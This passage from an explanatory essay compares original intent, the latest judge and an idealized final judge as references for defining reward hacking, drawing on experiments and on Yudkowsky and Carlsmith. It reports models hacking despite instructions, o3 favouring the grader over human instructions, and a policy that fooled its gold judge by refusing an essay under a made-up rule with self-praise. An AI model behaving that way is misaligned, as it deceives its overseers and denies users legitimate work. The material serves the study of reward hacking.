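A developer could hold original intent fixed in the same way while the judge changes. In the example, two of the three behaviours the model learned under J1 fail original intent, as scored against the first brief, and so do both behaviours it learned under J3. By this measure, hacking rose from two thirds of the learned behaviours to all of them. The calculation is consistent, but one of the J3 behaviours is reporting conflicts between sources, which the company had explicitly decided it wanted.

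If the first aim was mistaken, or the company has outgrown it, later improvements that depart from it count as hacks, so the measured rate can rise because the developer is fixing things. Training on the first aim would also lock the mistake in. A defender of original intent can reply that the purpose was to help customers and that reporting conflicts serves that purpose. The improvement then no longer counts as a hack, but comparing J1 with J3 now depends on someone applying a broad purpose in the same way to both. The purpose may give the right answer where the brief gives the wrong one, but it is much harder to apply consistently.

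### Whether intent can be known

So far, the argument has assumed that there was an intent for someone to recover. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* includes a simple model of how an intent gets lost on its way to a machine. A user starts with a latent intent $I$, which is a mental picture of the system they want. This includes what the paper calls its negative space, meaning the alternatives that the user has already considered and rejected, and the reasons for rejecting them. The user then writes a prompt $P$, and the agent works from $P$:

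$$I \longrightarrow P \longrightarrow \text{solution}$$

Because $P$ records only part of $I$, different intents can produce the same prompt. The missing part includes requirements the user never stated, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user rejected without recording them. For instance, a user may ask an agent to maximize test coverage and receive tests that run every line of a program without checking whether its logic is right. The user would have rejected these tests immediately, but nothing in the request ruled them out.

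The alternatives that designers rejected are especially relevant to their original intent. Two companies could both write the brief "full, definite and accurate". At the first, the designers tried answers that reported conflicts between sources and disliked them, but didn't mention this in the brief. At the second, the subject never came up. Judged by the cases the designers had in mind, reporting a conflict is a hack at the first company and has no verdict at the second. A reader couldn't find this difference in the identical briefs, but could find it in the minutes of the meeting, or perhaps by asking the designers soon enough.

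The latent-intent model is a framing that the paper's experiments do not test, since they concern an efficient way to detect hacks. Like inverse reward design, the model assumes that the intent existed before anyone wrote it down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that it assumes the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". The tokamak case fits this assumption well, because the physicists could explain their objection with a reason they had known for years. The practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study fit it less well, because some may have decided what they wanted only when they saw the outputs.

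One rough check is to ask designers separately to judge a disputed output and explain their verdicts, without showing them the revised judge. If they agree and their reasons rest on things they knew before training, an implicit intent is a fair explanation. If they disagree or keep changing their minds, they probably had no original intent about this kind of output.

### Whether models act on stated intent

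Other evidence comes from telling finished models what the designer wants and observing what they do. These tests measure task gaming, so they don't show which habits a faulty judge rewarded in training. But they help distinguish a model that lacks information about the designer's intent from one that has it and cheats anyway.

In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI models, measured how often hacking occurred under several wordings of the same request. Rogero reproduces the results:

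| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Request to keep to methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Request not to cheat | 80% |
| Request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Request to take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The direct appeal to the designer's intentions had the highest rate of hacking. The table doesn't give the number of attempts, so the differences could be small in absolute terms and don't establish that such appeals make hacking worse. With 20 attempts per prompt, for instance, 80% and 95% would be 16 and 19 hacks. It is clearer that none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

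*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* reports a similar result from separate experiments, one of which adapted a METR task. Among five models from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, and often did so when instructed not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the behaviour with one prompt per judgement, so the exact rates depend on how accurately it judged what the instructions ruled out.

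Roth and colleagues avoided this dependence with their planted shortcuts. They tested five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. One group of prompts gave only the rules, another told the model to follow them, and a third forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. Each group had three wordings, and each model played each game ten times per group. For all five models, the hack rate fell as the prompts became stricter, but it did not reach zero even when hacking was forbidden. Raising the stakes made little difference. Claude and Gemini hacked less when the prompts put more pressure on them to win, which Roth and colleagues found counterintuitive.

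The fall in the rate suggests that some of the hacking under the plain rules happened because the intent was unstated. If a game's rules don't mention files, a model that opens a file it can see has arguably violated only the researchers' list, but a model that opens it after reading an explicit ban doesn't have that excuse. Rogero also notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning, so they are unlikely to have simply missed them.

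An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, bears more directly on training. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards, then tested it on cases where human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. So although a clearer brief would make it easier to say afterwards which behaviours were hacks, a policy that has learned to follow the judge may still produce them.

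## Measuring against the latest judge

The latest-judge proposal counts a behaviour as a hack if an earlier judge passed it and the newest judge rejects it. In the example, J1 gave padding an 8 and J3 gives it a 2, so padding is a hack. The company can find this out by running J3 on saved answers, even if it can't reconstruct what people originally meant by "definite".

The newest judge also includes fixes for errors that developers found in earlier ones. Once someone has revised an essay rubric to fail bare titles, every later check with that rubric catches them. The newest judge also reflects changes of aim, so J3 passes the reports of conflicting sources that the company now wants. And developers have usually tested a recent judge on the kind of answers the model now gives. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems that change along with the policy, stresses this kind of testing because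 a reward model that is accurate on a fixed set of answers can become uninformative once the policy writes differently.

### What the newest judge can't catch

The main limit of this proposal takes two lines to prove. Let $J$ be the latest judge, and let $b$ be a behaviour that the model learned under $J$.

1. To be a hack, $b$ must pass the judge in force and fail the reference, so $J(b) \geq 5$ and $J(b) < 5$.
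2. No score satisfies both conditions, so $b$ is not a hack.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of $J$, so it would hold even for a judge that gave every answer full marks. A policy that learned all its habits under the newest judge has no hacks by definition, however badly it behaves. For example, the assured tone can't count as a hack until the company builds a J4. The invented sources pass J3 only because no revision has addressed them.

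Noisy judges are a small exception. A language model may grade the same answer 6 and then 4, and the answer would then count as a hack by chance. Averaging over many gradings removes this exception. Giving human raters more time or an answer key could also change their verdict, but that in effect makes them a new judge.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that measuring against the latest judge can miss severe reward hacking. In its experiments, policies trained on scores from language model judges all eventually received almost the highest possible scores from those judges, so by the latest-judge reference none of them hacked. By the standard of a larger gold judge that did not score the policies during training, those trained by judges that did not reason before scoring had hacked severely. Policies trained by reasoning judges improved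 by the same standard, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The same limit distorts comparisons over time. Measured against J3, two of the three behaviours the model learned under J1 are hacks, and neither of the two it learned under J3 is. A chart of hacking by generation would fall from 67% to zero, but its last point is always zero. If J4 rejected the assured tone, the figure for J3 would rise to 50%, although the answers were the same. Measuring the same behaviours against original intent gave the opposite trend.

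### Verdicts that depend on the date

A behaviour can also change status more than once. The thorough long answers became a hack when J2 replaced J1. Suppose the company later learns that most of its customers have moved back to large screens, and J4 scores long answers 8 again. They are then no longer a hack, even though the answers themselves haven't changed. A statement that long answers are a hack is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version of the judge.

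The company changed what it wanted on length and then changed back, and neither change corrected an error. If each revision had corrected an error, the reversals would be harmless, just as a scientific result can be withdrawn and then reinstated when better data come in.

How much this matters depends on the status of the newest judge's verdict. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game to draw the relevant distinction. Suppose players who have been keeping score themselves appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so a scorer who misses a goal has made a mistake even though the result stands. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer can't make a mistake,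 because there is no other rule to misapply. Hart was arguing against the view that law is whatever the courts say it is.

A developer can treat the latest judge in either way. If J3 is like the official scorer, its verdicts decide which answers the company blocks today, but J3 can still be wrong to give the invented sources an 8. The two-line proof then doesn't apply, because "J3 passes this" and "this is not a hack" are different claims. But the reference point is now the rule J3 is meant to apply, such as the company's current aims, and J3 is only the best available estimate of that rule.

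If J3 is itself the reference, the company is playing scorer's discretion, and J3 can't be wrong about the invented sources. It also can't have corrected J1's errors, because J1 was infallible too while it was the latest judge. So one of the proposal's main attractions, that the newest judge accounts for every error found so far, depends on a standard outside the judge.

Some cases fall between the two games. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart accepted that courts have discretion. He thought they make new rules at the margins of existing ones, but that this falls short of turning the law into scorer's discretion. Revisions of a judge may also add rules at the margins. Suppose the company's first brief had not mentioned definite answers. It would not have clearly implied how to treat reports of conflicting sources, so J3 would have settled an open question instead of correcting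 a mistake. Padding is different, because the designers would have rejected it from the start.

Hart also thought that if a scorer ignored the rule often enough and the players kept accepting the rulings, they would no longer be playing the original game. The same could happen to the company if swayed raters kept rewarding unsupported confidence through several more revisions. Its brief would still contain the word "accurate", but nothing in training would enforce accuracy.

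### Whether later judges are better

If the latest judge is an estimate of some other standard, it matters whether later estimates are better than earlier ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by repeating the cycle of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a policy. They use "overoptimisation" to mean that a policy fits its reward model so closely that the policy's score no longer reflects real quality.

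Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The reward models that trained it had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a further set of runs. A gold judge with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. Each iteration had six steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold judge labels the better answer in each pair.
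3. The researchers pool the new comparisons with all the earlier ones, take a sample from every round, or keep only the newest.
4. They train a fresh reward model to predict the labels, and use it alone or combine it with the earlier reward models.
5. They choose a starting policy, which can be the original model, the policy from the previous iteration, or a blend.
6. They train this policy on the reward for 6,000 steps, and the result writes the answers for the next iteration.

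They ran four iterations of each variant, usually with eight random seeds. One variant had only four seeds because they ran short of computing power.

To measure how far training had moved a policy $\pi$ from the original model $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

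Here $x$ is the instruction and $y$ an answer. The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the original model would rarely produce. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Answers in the study had at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a divergence of 200 nats means that tokens were, on a geometric average, more than twice as probable under the trained policy as under the original model. The training reward included a penalty for divergence, but its weight was only 0.0001, so 200 nats lowered the reward by 0.02 points.

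In the first iteration, policies that moved beyond about 200 nats collapsed, and their gold scores fell below zero. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. When the researchers also pooled all the preference data, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from one iteration to the next. The gains shrank after the third iteration, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores and found some disagreement that the averages had hidden. In every iteration, the reward model and the gold judge diverged again at high KL, most rapidly in the first.

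Pooling all the data worked better than sampling it or keeping only the newest comparisons, especially between 50 and 200 nats. With the small reward models, averaging the judges from all iterations was not significantly better than using the newest one alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the judges and training on the lowest score any judge gave both nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth iteration.

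Policies that continued from one iteration to the next did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second iteration and never recovered, with a mean gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, using the same data sampling method, improved every time. Blending the old and new policies helped on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's choices become less varied during training, which leaves it less able to find alternatives to its existing behaviour.

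The latest-judge reference is useful for policies that carry old habits forward. A habit learned under J1 and kept until J4 counts as a hack if it fails J4. But a policy that restarts with each new judge learns from reward only under the newest one, so by this reference it has no hacks. Wolf and colleagues could detect the remaining overoptimisation in their restarted policies only because they had the gold judge.

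The gold judge never changes, which also limits what the study can show about later judges. It supplies every label in every iteration, so the four reward models are successive estimates of one fixed set of preferences, and any improvement from one to the next is a corrected error. The study is good evidence that later judges can be better estimates of a fixed aim, but it doesn't test whether a company's later aim is better than its earlier one, or what happens when raters' own preferences shift.

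Even the advice to pool the data works only if the aim stays fixed. If the question-answering company pooled its comparisons from before and after it decided to prefer short answers, the older ones would teach the new judge to prefer long answers. Taking the lowest score from any version of the judge has a similar problem. In the example, the lowest scores are 2 for padding, 3 for thorough answers, 4 for the assured tone, 8 for invented sources and 2 for reports of conflicting sources. As a reference, this minimum catches the assured tone, which J3 alone can't, but it also rejects the reports of conflicting sources, which the company now wants. And if the company trained its next policy on the minimum, the two-line proof would apply to it too.

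The date of asking would stop mattering if the judge stopped changing. Wolf and colleagues describe this possibility with a definition from research on predictions that influence what they predict. A reward model with parameters $\phi_{PS}$ is performatively stable if

$$\phi_{PS} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_{PS})}\,\ell(x, y, \phi),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\phi_{PS})$ is the distribution of instructions and answers that results from training a policy on this reward model, and $\ell$ measures prediction error. Retraining the reward model on those answers just gives the same reward model back. There are known conditions under which repeated retraining converges quickly to such a point, but one of them is that a small change in the reward model leads to only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, so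 Wolf and colleagues can't guarantee such convergence even with a fixed gold judge.

### Judges that change during training

Several newer systems revise the judge within a single training run, so the latest judge may be only a few steps old. In Kim and colleagues' essay system, a second language model, called a meta-reward model, rewrites the rubric in three stages. It first checks whether the recent scores were right and whether the policy was exploiting a loophole, then proposes new criteria, examples and scoring ranges for each sampled essay, and finally merges the proposals into one rubric. Most of the meaningful changes came in the first five to ten revisions. Because the later rubrics had more criteria and wider scoring ranges, the raw reward could rise even if the essays did not improve.

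Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from rubrics written by people and add criteria at every training step. A language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a control policy, which is either the initial model or the version from the previous step. The comparing model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight. One hack that motivates the method is self-praise, in which an answer includes a claim that its own advice is highly relevant and the grader accepts the claim.

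Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal reason for adding criteria. They assume a complete set of true criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true reward would push the policy's parameters $\theta$, and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric pushes them. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\; \lVert w_I \rVert_1,$$

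where the square root reflects how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the result assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is a true one, and that the true set doesn't change. It therefore supports revisions that fill gaps in a fixed aim, and doesn't cover a revision that adds a mistaken criterion or changes the aim.

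*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Each training question has its own rubric. A language model writes the first criteria from search results, and these stay in place throughout training. At every step, the language model also reads several of the policy's answers and adds criteria that reward new strengths and penalize new faults, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. In a test run on a single question, which asked for a survey paper, some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The system added criteria against irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained it as training went on.

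To keep the rubric short, the system then drops any added criterion on which all the current answers score the same, and keeps only those of the rest that best separate the answers. This makes sense for training, which compares answers to the same question, because a criterion that gives them all the same score has no effect. But a penalty can then disappear once it has worked. Suppose an answer with stray code satisfies two criteria worth 1 point each, and a new rule takes off 1 point for the code. The score is the sum divided by the total positive weight, so it falls from 1 to 0.5. If the policy then stops writing stray code, the rule no longer separates the answers and the system drops it. The old answer would score 1 again. The system would also drop the rule if every answer contained stray code, because they would all lose the same point.

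The latest rubric in such a system therefore doesn't cover every error found so far. The same is true of Rezaei and colleagues' algorithm, which starts each step with an empty set of added criteria. A developer who wants to use such a judge as a reference would have to keep the discarded criteria and decide which still apply.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model and adds penalties to its score. A language model periodically searches the policy's outputs for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward, and a judge applies the resulting penalties to every output. Without the penalties, these flaws spread to most responses, and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model doesn't explicitly score.

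The four studies measure their results against different outside references:

| Study | Outside reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o's choices between pairs of essays | A rating of 1,244 with revisions and 1,111 with the starting rubric throughout, using the larger scoring model |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Unchanging human-written rubrics and public benchmarks | On the benchmark AlpacaEval, a win rate of 55.0% with added criteria and 46.4% with human-written ones alone |
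| Shao and colleagues | Three benchmarks with rubrics that people wrote or checked | Up to 2 points higher on average than with the first criteria alone |
| Baldo and colleagues | External benchmarks for clinical counselling and creative writing | Longer training and better results with penalties, against an eventual decline without them |

These results mostly concern overall quality, so they are indirect evidence about hacking. They also had to come from outside evaluations, because each of the four teams had just trained its policy on the newest version of its own judge and so could not use that version to show that the policy had stopped hacking.

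Outside references can give conflicting results, too. Kim and colleagues compared their method with a rubric that GPT-4o had helped to refine before training, using summaries of legislation. Their method's summaries overlapped more with summaries written by people, but GPT-4o's own comparisons gave the policy trained on the rubric a higher rating, 1,149 to 1,079. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was biased towards its own criteria, though they didn't test this. Shao and colleagues found that the training runs with the highest reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks, and suggest that a policy may learn preferences peculiar to the judge that trains it.

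*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a system that needs no human labels, external reward model or stronger teacher. It trains a rubric writer to produce criteria that lead a small, fixed judge to rank pairs of answers correctly, and it builds those pairs entirely from the policy's own output. If the method for building the pairs favours a bad habit, each new rubric may favour it too, and the judge using the latest rubric would keep approving it.

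## Measuring against an idealized final judge

Unlike the latest judge, the idealized final judge can reject a habit that every judge so far has approved. The term may refer to the verdicts on which the actual revisions eventually converge, or to the verdicts the company would reach with full information and time to reflect. In experiments, it usually means a stronger model's verdicts. These three sets of verdicts can conflict, even on something as plainly bad as the invented sources.

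### The limit, the informed judge and the gold judge

Suppose the company goes on revising its judge forever. Let $v_n(b)$ be the verdict of judge $J_n$ on behaviour $b$, which is a pass if $J_n(b) \geq 5$ and a fail otherwise. The behaviour has a limit verdict if there is a version $N$ such that

$$v_n(b) = v_N(b) \quad\text{for every } n \geq N.$$

The verdict may change any number of times before version $N$ but never after it. Padding scored 8, 2 and 2 under the first three judges. If every later judge also scores it below 5, its limit verdict is a fail, and $N = 2$. But if the company's customers keep switching between phones and large screens, the scores for thorough long answers could alternate between 8 and 3 forever. The verdict would then never settle, so it would have no limit.

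The definition uses verdicts rather than scores because either can settle without the other. Scores of 6, 7, 6, 7 never settle, yet every one of them is a pass. Scores given by $5 + (-1)^n/n$, which begin 4, 5.5, 4.67, 5.25, converge to 5 while the verdict alternates between fail and pass forever. The version $N$ can also differ between behaviours, so each verdict may eventually settle without there ever being a version at which all of them have. The "final judge" is then a list of limit verdicts that no actual judge ever gives together.

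A developer can't tell from a finite record whether version $N$ has arrived, since a verdict that has survived fifty revisions may change at the fifty-first. More seriously, the limit may be wrong. If nobody ever checks the citations, every judge will give the invented sources an 8, and their limit verdict will be a pass. If the company closes after J3, J3 is final by default, and the limit is just the latest judge again.

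The fully informed judge avoids this because its scores don't depend on what the company ever checks. It gives the score the company would give if it knew every relevant fact, had considered the arguments and had as much time to think as it wanted. The last column of the worked example contains this judge's scores.

A gold judge is an actual model, so a researcher can run it on thousands of answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, the gold judge came from a different model family than the training judge, and every 20 training steps it graded the policy's answers to questions unlike those in training. Whether a gold judge would reject the invented sources depends on whether it can look them up.

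### Errors that no judge has found

The case for an idealized reference is that a fully informed judge would reject the invented sources, which no judge so far has caught. Original intent also rules them out, but only because the first brief happened to require accuracy. If the brief had required only full and definite answers, original intent would have allowed them. Of the four references, only the idealized judge would both reject the invented sources and accept the reports of conflicting sources that the company now wants.

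It also supplies the outside standard that the latest-judge proposal lacked, so J3 can be wrong even while it is the newest.

The best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), addresses the much larger question of what goal to give a superintelligent AI. Its answer is roughly what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. In Yudkowsky's opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew better. Raters who approve an answer with invented sources are in Fred's position, since they want an accurate answer and wrongly believe they have one.

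Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be less simple than Fred's. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how random or unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who won't want a banana if they get one but will complain if they don't. The verdict on the invented sources involves little of any of these, because showing a rater that a cited article doesn't exist would probably be enough to convince them. The verdict on the thorough long answers involves more.

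### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Although one fact settles Fred's case, facts may not settle the question of length. Suppose the company studies what happens to 100 customers who receive long answers and 100 who receive short ones. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Answers | Customers who decide well | Customers who decide badly | Customers who give up |
|---|---|---|---|
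| Long | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| Short | 72 | 18 | 10 |

Short answers lead to 15 more good decisions and 15 more bad ones. Count a good decision as 1, giving up as 0 and a bad decision as $-w$, where $w$ is how much harm a bad decision does compared with the benefit of a good one. The advantage of short answers is then

$$(72 - 18w) - (57 - 3w) = 15(1 - w).$$

Short answers are better if $w$ is below 1, and long answers if it is above 1. The company can know every figure in the table without knowing $w$, because the table doesn't show how much the company should mind.

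The order in which a team considers the evidence could settle $w$ either way. One team at the company might begin with letters from customers who made expensive mistakes, and conclude that a bad decision does twice as much harm as a good one does good. With $w = 2$, long answers win 51 to 36. Another team might begin by interviewing customers who don't mind an occasional mistake and are grateful for any quick answer, and settle on $w = 0.5$. Short answers then win 63 to 55.5. If each team then reads the other's material, it finds no fact that contradicts its own weighting, because the weighting was never a prediction. Each team may well keep its weighting, so with the same information, one would score the long answers 8 and the other would score them 3.

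Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, discusses this kind of path dependence as a problem for the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. A person who read the same books and had the same experiences in a different order might end up with different values. A defender of the view can object that an ideal reflector would consider all the evidence at once. That removes the effect of order, but the reflector still needs a source for $w$.

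Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right method of reflection. The first specifies it without reference to anyone's attitudes, for instance as whatever full information leads to, but the two teams already share full information. The second uses the method the person currently prefers. But the company's staff may disagree about whether to start with the letters or the interviews, and if their current preference determined the method, they could never be wrong about it. The third uses the method the person would choose after idealization. This is circular and too easy to satisfy, because each team, after finishing, would recommend the order that led to its own conclusion, since it would think that order gave the right answer.

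Requiring the judge to be fully informed raises a further difficulty for the assured tone. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists, and asks whether someone has to read it to be fully informed. An altruist who would call it brainwashing before reading it would think afterwards that they had learned something. The raters for J3 came to like confident answers by reading many of them, and a judge that had read every answer the model could write might do the same. The assured tone gets a 2 in the example on the assumption that an informed judge would notice the missing caveats and still care about accuracy. That assumption is reasonable, but making it means deciding in advance which effects of reading the answers count as information.

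Yudkowsky anticipated some of this, writing that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each consistent by its own standard, and that he would accept any of them that made a good place to live. This reply may be adequate for choosing a future, since several outcomes can be good enough. It doesn't help much with defining reward hacking, because the long answers count as a hack by the standard of one endpoint and not the other.

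Carlsmith concludes that people can't settle all their values by trying to match an idealized self, and have to decide some of them. If he is right, the company has to choose $w$, and when it builds a J4 around that choice, it is setting an aim rather than correcting an error.

### Agreement on clear cases

A defender of the idealized judge can accept all this and still use it for the cases on which the different idealizations agree. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of judges that could result from acceptable ways of reflecting. A behaviour $b$ is then a clear hack if

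$$J_{\text{in force}}(b) \geq 5 \quad\text{and}\quad I(b) < 5 \ \text{ for every } I \in \mathcal{I}.$$

It is clearly not a hack if every judge in $\mathcal{I}$ passes it, and otherwise the question stays open. In the example, the question stays open only for the long answers, which seems right if the facts about them don't settle it.

Carlsmith allows for this kind of agreement too. His idealized selves might disagree about much, but he doubts that any plausible one would devote its resources to eating bricks. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, would have the AI do what people would want after extrapolation only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. Its example of a clear case is that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips.

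In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky also asked for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A developer could apply the same asymmetry by withdrawing a reward when most plausible idealizations reject a behaviour, and adding a new one only when nearly all approve. In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky moved his rules about agreement out of the initial design because he worried that they would make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to undo.

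The partial-agreement reply depends heavily on which idealizations count as acceptable. If $\mathcal{I}$ includes a judge that came to love padding through reflection, padding is no longer a clear hack. If $\mathcal{I}$ contains a single judge, every case is settled, but only because someone has chosen that judge. The reply is most convincing for the invented sources, because it is hard to describe how learning more could lead a company that wants accurate answers to accept a nonexistent source.

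Someone also has to estimate what the idealized judges would say, and that estimate is hard to check. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. He worried that people are bad at recognising moral progress in advance. He thought most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. A company that accepts an idealized verdict only when its current staff agree has the same problem, since it would reject the corrections its staff aren't ready for.

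### A judge that is right by definition

Experiments avoid the estimate by using a model as the final judge. The method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who wanted to measure, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, how far a policy can optimize an imperfect reward model before the policy's real quality falls. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier project in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models.

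They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

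The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the size of the small reward model. The initial policy's score is set to zero. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize noticeably more. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

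These results are good evidence about what happens when a policy optimizes an estimate of a fixed standard, and later studies, including Wolf and colleagues' work on repeated rounds of training, adopted the same design. But the results can't show that the standard is final. Gao and colleagues defined the ground truth as whatever the gold model outputs, so an answer that the gold model wrongly scores highly counts as good. Measuring against the latest judge has the same problem, since it can't reveal that judge's own errors. The gold model was trained on human preferences and may carry errors from that training.

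### A gold judge that the policy fooled

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as its gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its judgements, then used the smaller judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. Based on the gold scores alone, the judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to have solved reward hacking.

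The researchers then read the answers and found that one policy, trained from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, had refused a request for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. Its answer said that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It then added a marker that falsely suggested the answer had ended, praise for its own refusal, and a made-up rule banning exactly the essay the user wanted. All 100 of the policy's answers that the researchers inspected used the same strategy, which was a success when measured against the gold judge but a hack by the standard of anyone who wanted an essay.

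They tried to repair the judge by changing the format and content of its instructions and adding rules aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't catch it. The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't part of the experiment. On the creative writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The same policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, so the deception was less effective there. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, used a similar set of tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

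*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, concludes that the reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge". This happened even though the gold judge was kept out of the policy's training.

The reason may be that the successful smaller judges had first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers also trained judges by reinforcement learning alone. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the two methods produced nearly the same agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers (85.1 against 85.9 out of 100). Yet policies trained by the judges that hadn't copied the reasoning hacked in the ordinary way, scoring well with their own judge and badly with the gold one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* concludes that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential. One possible explanation,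 which the experiments don't test directly, is that judges that copied the reasoning also learned the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one of them had also learned to exploit the gold judge.

### The same judges with and without a rubric

A panel of judges is harder to fool than a single judge, at least if its members make different mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as their reference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. The study of reasoning judges used gpt-oss-120b as the final authority, but here its judgments were checked against the panel's.

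Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test questions, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Like the partial-agreement rule, requiring a unanimous panel counts only the clear cases, so the measured rate is conservative.

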